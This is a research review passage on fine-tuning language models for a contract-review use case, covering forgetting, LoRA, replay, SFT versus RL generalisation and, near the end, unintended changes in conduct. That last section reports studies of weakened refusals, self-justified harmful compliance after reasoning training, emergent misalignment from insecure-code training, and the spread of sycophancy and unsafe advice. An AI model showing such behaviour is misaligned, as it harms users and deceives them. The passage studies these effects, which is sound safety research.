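U = (change in new-task score) + (change in average score on older abilities)

Suppose one version of the contract model gains 20 points on risk lists and loses 12 elsewhere, while another gains 19 and loses 2. The first has a U of 8 and the second a U of 17, so the company should choose the second. The researchers also tested a rule that sets a limit on forgetting, such as 2 points, and picks the version with the largest gain within that limit.

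They then compared SFT and SDFT, choosing settings for each by the first rule. The retention score this time covered nine abilities, including refusing harmful requests. The third task was the Multistate Bar Examination, a multiple-choice test for American lawyers.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | SDFT gain | SDFT loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
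| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods are about equal on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam, where it gained 18.5 points and SFT only 7.3 when forgetting was limited to 3 points. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before the damage became severe. It can still cause forgetting, however, and choosing its settings by bar-exam score alone added 3.1 points of forgetting for only 0.1 points of extra gain. Training with SDFT costs about 1.9 times as much as with SFT.

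For the contract company, the bar exam is the most relevant of the three tasks, and also the one where careful tuning helped SFT least. But many of its questions are rewordings of training questions, so part of the gain is memorisation. The tool-use results are even less reliable, because Joshi and colleagues had to choose the settings and report the scores on the same 97 examples. That set also leaves out 32 of the original benchmark's 100 examples, many of them difficult, and adds 29 that are much easier to improve on.

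The rule can miss a serious loss in one ability because the retention score averages nine abilities. A 9-point fall in one of them lowers the score by only 1 point. After bar-exam training, the IFEval score fell by about 23 points with either method, and the score on harder mathematics fell by 19 with SFT and 2 with SDFT. A company that cares about refusals or instruction following should probably set a separate limit on the loss in each.

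Multiple-choice benchmarks can also understate the damage. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require the model to write an answer, but by only 3 to 8 points on average on MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA. The model may still know the material but have trouble producing a usable answer, which users would still notice.

Joshi and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the work of training candidate models and running nine tests on each. Three of the tests (MMLU, harder mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts) led to the same choices as all nine. They also tried starting with the smallest batch size and searching over learning rates, lowering the rate whenever the older abilities had dropped by more than 2 points. This search required four training runs per task instead of 21. It found the same settings for chemistry and tool use, but its settings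 for the bar exam were 2.7 points worse on U.

They had hoped to find a warning sign that didn't require running any old tests, but neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved separated the harmful runs from the safe ones. They don't report trying KL divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues had recommended for this purpose.

### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

The evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting has become weaker as the tests have become more realistic. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(base‖new) and forgetting, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. With a reliable predictor, a company could measure how much fine-tuning had changed its model's outputs on contracts and estimate the damage to the model's other abilities.

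One reason suggested by their figures is that a safe divergence for one task is a poor guide to what is safe for another. After SFT on its own earlier answers to MMLU questions, Llama 3.2 1B had a divergence of 39 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. After the same procedure on Countdown, it had a divergence of 797 but lost 25.3 points. Even within MMLU, SFT on the larger model's answers caused more divergence than SFT on Llama 1B's own answers, but less forgetting.

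KL divergence predicted forgetting least well in Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal's *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026). They trained models on documents instead of tasks, using either 5,000 invented news stories or 3,226 biomedical texts. For two models, they correlated KL divergence with drops in IFEval and mathematics scores. With the news stories, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. With the biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, as low as −0.55, so a larger divergence tended to go with less forgetting.

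However, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, each correlation is based on six trained models. With so few, a correlation of at least 0.55, positive or negative, would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting overall, so there was less to predict. These results are a good reason not to use KL divergence in place of retention tests, though they don't refute the KL account.

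In October 2026, Liang and colleagues described an effect of a teacher's preferred phrasing that may explain why the two sets of correct digit labels led to different results. In their simulations, RL still caused little forgetting when they corrupted some of the rewards. But they compared SFT and RL at matching learning rates, and Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that each method needs its own learning rate. Whether phrasing causes much of the forgetting in language models remains untested.

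On-policy data may be a good way to limit forgetting, but it doesn't seem to be the only one. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' own method, DiSC, only the teacher receives the beginning of a document, and training moves the student's predictions for the next sentence towards the teacher's. The student generates no text, so the training isn't on-policy. Yet Qwen2.5-7B learned more of the news with DiSC than with ordinary fine-tuning, and lost 3 points on IFEval instead of 15.

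Instruction following, mathematics and code had improved most in post-training, and they declined most when the models were trained on new documents. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier improvement and the later loss was 0.83 or higher for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Fine-tuning seems to move a model part of the way back towards its state before post-training.

### LoRA

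*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA, which freezes the original weights, learns less than full fine-tuning and also forgets less. Later results mostly support the finding that it learns less, but whether it forgets less depends on the task.

The clearest support comes from an experiment on BERT, a small language model from 2018. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT learned several tasks in a row. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but the fully fine-tuned model still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

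When fine-tuned on Padmanabhan and colleagues' news stories, Qwen2.5-7B lost 4.8 points on IFEval with LoRA and 14.9 with full fine-tuning. But it also learned less with LoRA, scoring 35.6 on questions about the news, compared with 40.9 for full fine-tuning. Those full fine-tuning runs used the learning rate that gave the best news score. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning scored 36.3 on the news and lost 4.0 points on IFEval, slightly better than LoRA on both. Much of LoRA's apparent protection could therefore come from learning less, which a company can also achieve by lowering the learning rate.

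In translation, *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that LoRA caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Its explanation is that the base models could already translate well, so the task required less change than the code and mathematics tasks Biderman and colleagues used. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) still credits LoRA with less forgetting but warns that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate. By August 2026, *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) treated forgetting under LoRA as a known problem and proposed a remedy.

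In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 205 million parameters on general web text and then on mathematics. With LoRA, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more of the web text than with full fine-tuning. The model is tiny by current standards, but the result shows that freezing the original weights, as LoRA does, doesn't guarantee retention.

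### Mixing in old data

Replay is the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). It can also help with the new task. The same paper reports that replay made target data up to 2.06 times as efficient in Kotha and Liang's *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026). But replay did not make up for having too little data from the new field in pre-training.

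Most companies don't have their base model's original training data, but Marek and colleagues found that text generated by the model can replace it. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, it produced text resembling its pre-training data, such as the start of a medical abstract or a Python program. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on the generated text. This almost eliminated forgetting. Using public text from the Olmo 3 project instead worked equally well.

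How the training uses the old text also matters. When Marek and colleagues dropped the penalty and trained the model to predict the Olmo text, it forgot more than with no replay. They attribute this to the Olmo text also being new to Llama, which gave the model two new things to learn instead of one. A company that trains on its contracts mixed with general internet text could make the same mistake.

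That experiment tested retention on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks, which is a concern because scores on such tests changed little in Joshi and colleagues' runs. Text resembling pre-training data may not protect instruction following or refusals, since models learn those mainly in post-training. The developers of Jupiter-N, a customized version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had an easier time because Nvidia publishes its post-training data. According to *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), they mixed some of that data with new examples from the unmodified model to preserve conversation and instruction following. The contract company could do something similar by having its base model answer a range of ordinary requests before training starts.

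Replay also saves time. Marek and colleagues found that it allowed fast training with little forgetting, whereas halving an already low learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates needed. Replay stops working when the model has no spare capacity. After they trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, far more than it could absorb, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers now train some small commercial models on even more text per parameter, so this limit may affect companies that choose a small model to save money.

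### Small models and public benchmarks

These experiments can show what causes forgetting because they change one part of the training while holding the base model and the tests fixed. Most of the language models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and some had far fewer. Model size made little difference within that range. Joshi and colleagues got the same main results with 14 billion parameters as with 7 billion. The leading commercial models are much larger, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the link between KL divergence and forgetting is unknown at that scale.

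The example answers also differ from most companies' data because stronger language models wrote many of them, often with the reasoning spelled out. A lawyer's terse risk list may be much further from anything the base model would write, and if the theory is right, SFT on such lists would cause more forgetting than it did in these experiments.

Researchers have to use public benchmarks as a proxy for everything else a model can do. Most of the nine abilities that Joshi and colleagues measured rose and fell together, so three tests could replace all nine. But an ability outside the benchmarks may not follow the same pattern. No test in these studies includes a German lease, so the contract company would have to collect some and have a lawyer mark the risks.

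## Experiments on whether the new skill carries over to new problems

A model customized on supply contracts can keep all its original abilities and still be little use on a German lease, because what it learned may apply only to supply contracts. In early 2025, an influential study concluded that new skills carry over to new problems after RL but not after SFT. Later experiments attributed much of the difference to the training data and the length of training.

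### The original claim

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks whose rules they could change. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-domain test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model follows directions through real city streets. Training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the out-of-domain test used relative ones such as "slightly left".

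The table gives the out-of-domain scores as percentages. For navigation, they are the share of individual steps the model got right.

| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

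RL also did better when only the appearance changed, for example when the model trained on black suits and then had to play with red ones.

RL started from a model that had already been through some SFT, a step the paper's title leaves out. Chu and colleagues found that without it, the model's output format was too unstable for RL to work. RL's advantage in the card game was modest in absolute terms, since the RL-trained model still failed on about 85% of hands under the new rule.

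The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in navigation is suspiciously large, because a model that has just learned to follow directions through a city probably retains some understanding of how streets connect. It may have kept answering "north" when the only valid answers were "left" and "right".

### Prompts that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to solve Sokoban using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the prompt renamed the commands, for example to the numbers 1 to 4, and both models scored zero after SFT on bare answers.

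The researchers then built a "fake" version of the test, in which the prompt still asked for numbers but the puzzle program accepted only the old words. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%, almost the same as on the original task. The models could still play Sokoban, but they ignored the part of the prompt that named the commands, which had never changed during training. Early in training they had mostly used the new commands correctly, but they lost this ability as SFT went on.

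The explanation doesn't fit every case. In the card game, Llama behaved the same way, but Qwen scored only 1% on the fake version and kept some ability to use new card values.

To break the habit, Lin and colleagues chose four random words as the commands for each training puzzle and stated their meanings in the prompt. They also tried adding worked reasoning, in which the example answer shows the steps leading to each move. These are Qwen's success rates on Sokoban, in percent:

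| Training | Original commands | Numbers | Random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed prompt, bare answers | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, varied prompts, bare answers | 91 | 89 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT, fixed prompt, worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 28 |
| SFT, varied prompts, worked reasoning | 100 | 98 | 100 | 40 |
| RL after a short period of SFT | 90 | 69 | 55 | 10 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed commands but did not help with harder puzzles. Worked reasoning helped with those. SFT with both varied prompts and worked reasoning beat RL in nearly every test. The exception was a card game with five cards instead of four, where Llama solved 37% of hands after RL and 23% after the combined SFT.

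The comparison is less favourable to SFT than it looks. The worked reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, a newer model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so the best SFT results depended on earlier RL training. They report no RL run with varied prompts, though varied prompts might have improved RL too. They chose each model's checkpoint (saved version) by its average score across the tests, including the out-of-domain ones. As they acknowledge, the study covers only two tasks and two models.

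Varying the prompt would still be an easy precaution for the contract company. Suppose the prompts in all 1,800 training examples specify risk ratings of "high", "medium" or "low". A short script could change the scale to "red", "amber" and "green" in some examples and to 3, 2 and 1 in others, stating the scale in the prompt and changing the ratings to match, without a lawyer having to reread anything. But the Sokoban models learned to use only the part of the prompt that varied, so this might not make the model pay more attention to the rest of its instructions.

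### The dip and the recovery

In the Sokoban experiment, longer SFT made the models worse at following new instructions. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case where longer training had the opposite effect. They fine-tuned models that had only been pre-trained, using 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The solutions included long passages in which Qwen3-32B tried approaches, checked them and backtracked. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers.

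After one epoch, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics, had gained little in science and coding, and had become worse at following instructions and at ordinary chat. This matched earlier reports that SFT doesn't generalise. But when the researchers continued training for eight epochs, most of the scores that had fallen recovered and then rose above their starting points.

Early in training, as accuracy fell, answers grew much longer, and the model often explored one unproductive path after another. Answers then became shorter as accuracy recovered. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model first copies the look of careful reasoning and only later learns to reason carefully. A company that stopped training after one epoch might therefore wrongly conclude that its data were bad.

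Repetition mattered more than the number of different problems. With the number of updates fixed at 640, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Eight passes through all 20,000, in larger batches, did best at 63.3%. However, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics, when training used twice as many epochs and a high learning rate that never decreased.

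The team then repeated the eight-epoch training on other data. The results for Qwen3-14B, in percent, were:

| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Long worked reasoning | 95.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions without the exploratory reasoning | 82.4 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
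| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Worked reasoning from an arithmetic puzzle | 91.5 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

Training on the human-written solutions lowered every score in the table, including mathematics. These solutions were short and sometimes skipped steps, so of the training data compared here, they are the most like a busy lawyer's list of risks. Training on the arithmetic puzzle, Countdown, raised the science score by almost nine points, even though the puzzle contains no science. Ren and colleagues think the model carried over a procedure for working through problems, including checking results and going back when an approach fails.

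Some models benefited less. Given the same long solutions, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters made little or no progress, even in mathematics, and kept writing long answers. InternLM2.5-20B, an older model, raised its science score from 20.9% to 41.4%, but its IFEval score fell by 4.2 points. Part of its science gain may only reflect a more usable answer format, since its starting score was below the 25% or so expected from guessing on GPQA-Diamond's four-option questions.

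The same training made the models less safe. Ren and colleagues found that all three models they tested on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, complied much more often after training on the long solutions. The increase was much smaller when the exploratory reasoning was removed from those solutions before training. Before training, the models often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, they tended to begin with a warning, justify answering (for instance, "for educational purposes") and then supply the harmful details.

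An automatic check found this kind of self-justification in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without the exploratory reasoning and 67.3% after training with it. Across checkpoints of the model trained on long solutions, its frequency correlated with harmful compliance at 0.98. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to keep going when they met an obstacle, and came to treat their own refusals as obstacles. If so, the loss of safety is itself a case of a skill carrying over. A company that tested this model only on reasoning would have missed that loss.

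They also compared SFT with RL on the same problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but results for general abilities were mixed. This doesn't show that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computing power and RL is sensitive to the design of the reward.

### Why longer training helped here

Ren and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the same rate, it lost almost half of its IFEval score, and gentler settings prevented most of that loss. The advice to train for longer therefore seems to contradict the advice to make small updates.

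One reason for the difference is that Joshi and colleagues started with a model that had already been through post-training. Ren and colleagues chose models that had not, so that they could study new abilities separately from the loss of old ones. Those models had fewer abilities to lose, and thousands of well-organised answers to questions may have taught them some of what post-training normally would.

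The two teams also measured different things. An IFEval score of 68.9 was a gain of 4.7 points for Qwen3-14B, but it would have been a loss of 4.4 for Joshi and colleagues' model, which started at 73.3. Ren and colleagues' models could already refuse harmful requests to some extent before fine-tuning, and they got worse at it, as the research on forgetting would predict.

Neither study shows whether a post-trained model would recover from the dip if SFT continued long enough. The contract company would start from such a model, and its examples are terse lists without worked reasoning, so small steps and regular retention tests seem safer. If it later trains on long reasoning, it should test several checkpoints before giving up.

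### Giving SFT as much data as RL

RL usually trains a model on far more answers than SFT does. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. In RL, the model made eight attempts at each problem, while SFT began with one correct solution per problem. RL raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve other kinds of reasoning. SFT did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other kinds.

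The researchers then gave SFT more to learn from, in stages:

- With about 15,000 examples, one for each problem that the source model could solve, SFT clearly trailed RL outside mathematics.
- With about 39,000 examples, matching the number of correct attempts in the RL run, it came close.
- With about 138,000 examples, matching all of RL's attempts, it did as well as RL or slightly better. About 98,000 of these examples had wrong final answers, which may still have helped because many of the steps were right.

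Skills learned from solutions by the RL-trained version of the same model carried over better than those learned from solutions by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and a mixture of the two sources did better than either. In the largest dataset, the best mixture took 90% of its examples from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and SFT on it beat RL outside mathematics. A company could not use this recipe to avoid RL, because it would need to finish an RL run to get the data.

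Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include rare ways of solving a problem. They had another model label the solutions and found 138 methods, a few common and many rare. Models trained on more solutions per problem used the rare methods more often in other subjects, and solved more questions with them.

A theorem about a simple one-layer network supports this account. Suppose each question has K correct methods, and each new problem requires a particular one. RL learns all K methods, because the network starts with no preference among them. SFT reliably learns a method that makes up at least 1/log K of the examples for that question. If the new problems need only methods whose share is 1/K or less, the SFT-trained network answers correctly with a probability of at most one half. Real models start with preferences among methods, and RL can strengthen them, so RL probably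 learns fewer methods in practice than the theorem implies.

Some of the gap in these experiments may reflect how answers were marked rather than how well the models reason. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%. The model trained on single solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the marking program probably couldn't find an answer in most of that model's responses.

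*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the difference to the training data, here for models that handle images, and narrows it by filtering the SFT examples. The choice of method still matters, because RL generates varied answers as it trains, whereas a company using SFT has to collect that variety itself. The contract company might benefit from collecting several good risk lists per contract, written by different lawyers, even if that meant covering fewer contracts.

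### Tests in medicine, customer service and graphics

Researchers like card games and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Three studies tested whether new skills carry over to new problems in fields closer to ordinary business use. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to extract information from Italian medical records and answer exam questions. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) trained models to choose from a list of options, as a company does when it sends a customer's message to the right department. In *TURTLEAI*, Wen, Staub and Singla (2026) trained models to write Python code that reproduces a drawing.

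The table shows one model from each study. Each arrow runs from the score before customization to the score after it, in percent.

| Model and training | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Italian medical text | 36.8 → 63.9 | Other Italian medical datasets: 33.2 → 39.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, customers' intentions | 69.0 → 76.7 | Other kinds of decision: 81.4 → 74.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, code for clean drawings | 11.8 → 35.3 | Hand-drawn copies: 7.8 → 6.9 |

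In the Italian study, one model kept about a quarter of its gain out of domain. The other two models that Ferrazzi and colleagues tested out of domain, a Llama and a Gemma with roughly a billion parameters each, kept about 29% and 11% of theirs. These figures are rough because the in-domain test covered five kinds of task and the out-of-domain test covered only two, but restricting the comparison to those two gives a similar range, 13% to 34%.

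The tuned Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen3-32B, a general model almost 20 times its size, by 9.2 points on the kinds of data it had trained on, but trailed it by 22.4 points on the unfamiliar datasets. A hospital that ran only the in-domain test would choose the small model, and might then find that it performed poorly when another department started using it.

In the customer-service study, none of the gain carried over to new problems. After training only on customers' intentions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 6.5 points lower on JevBench, a set of 231 varied decisions, and answered "yes" to yes-or-no questions 49 times instead of 36. Adding reasoning problems and long documents to the training data reduced the drop to 1.3 points, and the model kept most of its gain on customers' intentions.

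The best version used this broader mixture with LoRA and a penalty for changing the model's other predictions. It scored 84.0% on JevBench, up from 81.4%, a difference of only six questions. Li and Wagle had also chosen some of the training data after looking at the model's mistakes on JevBench, so they describe these results as exploratory. Even on customers' intentions, the tuned model scored 75.4%, well below the 86.0% that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored without any customization.

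The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B gained far more from the training. Its score on customers' intentions rose from 22.2% to about 60%, and its JevBench score improved by a point or two with the same broader mixture. Much of the gain came from learning to pick an option in the required form, which the larger model could already do.

In the graphics study, the hand-drawn pictures were copies of the clean ones and had the same correct programs, so the test measures robustness as much as generalisation. The tuned 72-billion-parameter model solved 36 of the 102 clean drawings but only seven of the hand-drawn copies, one fewer than before training. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, solved 37 clean drawings and 29 hand-drawn copies. Large general models are not always robust, though. OpenAI's o3 solved 41 clean drawings but only nine hand-drawn copies.

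Wen and colleagues generated their training set in rounds, each nearly ten times the size of the last, but adding more data of the same kind didn't improve performance on hand-drawn pictures after the first round. Worked reasoning helped another model, Pixtral-12B, which solved ten of the hand-drawn tasks when its training data included descriptions and explanations, and none without them.

The model also got worse at ordinary programming, even though it wrote Python throughout its training. The score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, fell from 85.4% to 67.7% for the 72-billion-parameter model and from 70.7% to 28.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

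Results from other medical studies are similarly uneven. *RSIMed* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to diagnose rare diseases, then tested it on 525 professional tasks, including consultations and clinical writing. The model scored 30.3% of the available marks, 1.2 percentage points more than its base model. Two general models, Kimi-K2.6 and Grok-4.3, scored 33.5% and 41.5%.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), SFT on a single diagnostic task raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on English medical exam questions by 5.5 points but lowered its score on Chinese ones by 2.6. RL changed a 7-billion-parameter model's scores by no more than a point in either language. Because the models differ in size, the better retention can't be attributed to RL, but the SFT result shows why a model intended for use in two languages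 should be tested in both.

Customization can fail even in the field it targets. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, with its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. The medical model did worse on both and was more overconfident about specialist terms.

### How far away the new problems are

Researchers choose their own definitions of out of domain, and some are much more demanding than others. *MedGPT-oss* (2026), which describes a medical model that reads images, counts every dataset of medical image questions as out of distribution except the one the model trained on. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on sports scenarios became more accurate on healthcare scenarios, but the same software had generated both, and the problems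 had the same form.

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) reports a harder test, in which models trained to play Twenty Questions had to question a simulated patient before answering a clinical question. The 7-billion-parameter model improved, particularly in judging when it had enough information to answer, but results for the 14-billion-parameter model were mixed. A result like this is better evidence of a general skill than good scores on another set of medical exam questions.

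Some studies report no tests outside the field the model was tuned for. *Tug of Watts* (2026), for example, reports that medical tuning raised Qwen3-14B's average score on medical benchmarks from 74.7% to 81.0%. That is useful to someone who needs a model to answer medical exam questions, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a patient's letter.

The contract company could order its own tests by how much they differ from the training data, starting with supply contracts from another firm, then English leases, then German ones. It should report the scores separately, because an average could hide where the model stops working. If the model does well on English leases but badly on German ones, the problem is probably the law or the language, and training on more supply contracts won't solve it.

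A good score on German leases would be just as easy to misread. Ren and colleagues' mathematics problems can't have taught Qwen3-14B much biology or chemistry, so most of the knowledge behind its higher science score must already have been in the model. In Li and Wagle's study, scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test that their training data didn't cover, changed by at most about a point. Fine-tuning seems to do much more to help a model use what it already knows than to teach it new facts. The company's model may handle German leases well only because its pre-training data included plenty of German law. The same customization could fail in a country whose law that data barely covered.

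With public benchmarks, the model may also have been trained on the questions themselves. Li and Wagle removed any training example that shared 13 consecutive words with a test, but a company can't do this for pre-training data that the developer keeps private. Even fifty leases that have never been online are a better test.

The base model also has to be tested under good conditions, or fine-tuning can seem to help more than it does. Ferrazzi and colleagues gave their base model four worked examples and used software that forced its output into a valid format. With a bare prompt, Qwen3-1.7B would have scored 24.2% instead of 36.8%, and the in-domain gain from fine-tuning would have appeared to be 40 points instead of 27. Li and Wagle also let the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B reason for up to 4,096 tokens before choosing an answer. It scored 94.8% on JevBench, almost 11 points more than the best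 version they had fine-tuned to answer immediately.

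## Experiments on unintended changes in conduct

The contract company has reason to check that its model still declines requests involving fraud or weapons as the base model did, even though its training examples contain nothing about either. Experiments since 2023 have found that training on ordinary data can weaken refusals, and that training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model harmful on subjects the examples don't cover.

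### Weaker refusals after ordinary training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, leading models at the time, on public datasets of everyday requests with helpful answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories prohibited by OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5.

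| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

This took a single pass through the data, and the team used the officially recommended settings for Llama. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, though Joshi and colleagues later got good retention from small batches with a much lower learning rate. Requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected.

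Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have lost some of their safety training, or that learning to be helpful conflicts with learning to refuse. The contract company's data could have the same effect, because all 1,800 training requests get a full answer.

An obvious fix is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. Adding 250 of these to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 31.8% to 21.8%, still far above the original 5.5%. Adding 1,000 did no better, with a rate of 22.1%.

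Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K's school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful answers did. Training on Ren and colleagues' long mathematics solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

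In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which a user made an ordinary coding request and received insecure code without asking for it or being warned. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports such answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. The test questions were innocent, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" This failure differs from weaker refusals, which appear only when a user asks for something harmful.

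The original study had two controls. In one, the model was trained on secure code written for the same requests. In the other, it was trained on the same insecure code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues hypothesized that the model had learned something about the intentions of an assistant that would write such code unasked.

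Emergent misalignment is well established. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, including LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible rank. The training examples don't have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers that expressed popular tastes did not have this effect.

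In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on a narrow task gave far worse answers to some test questions than to others, and that a model's internal signals before training could predict which questions these would be. They also varied the learning schedule, looking for a run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well without the broad harm, but found no strong example.

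Researchers still disagree about the cause. Several explanations involve directions inside the model that correspond to a kind of character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) instead examines whether the spread should be expected from how similarly the base model represents different prompts.

As with forgetting, a model's misbehaviour score means little without the base model's for comparison. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore measures the change from the base model on eight kinds of misbehaviour, compares each bad dataset with a matched harmless one, and reports lost ability separately.

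### Predicting how far a trait spreads

If a bad trait gets into the training data, it would help to know how common it will become elsewhere. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in November that a trait's rate outside the training domain has a roughly linear relationship with its rate inside that domain.

They trained five instruction-following models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions with bad answers, to teach two traits. The first was giving unsafe advice, taught through medical or extreme-sports questions and then tested on subjects such as cooking and home repair. The second was sycophancy, or agreeing with users regardless of the facts, taught through legal or medical questions. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings to produce models that showed each trait anywhere from rarely to almost always.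 Another language model judged the answers.

A straight line doesn't suit raw percentages, which can't go below 0 or above 100. The probit transform stretches both ends of the scale. It replaces a rate with the point on a standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that has that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The relationship is then:

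probit(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β × probit(in-domain rate)

Here α is the intercept and β is the slope. Miller and colleagues showed in 2021 that classifier accuracy follows this kind of line, a pattern they called accuracy on the line. Mukherjee and colleagues applied the idea to conduct.

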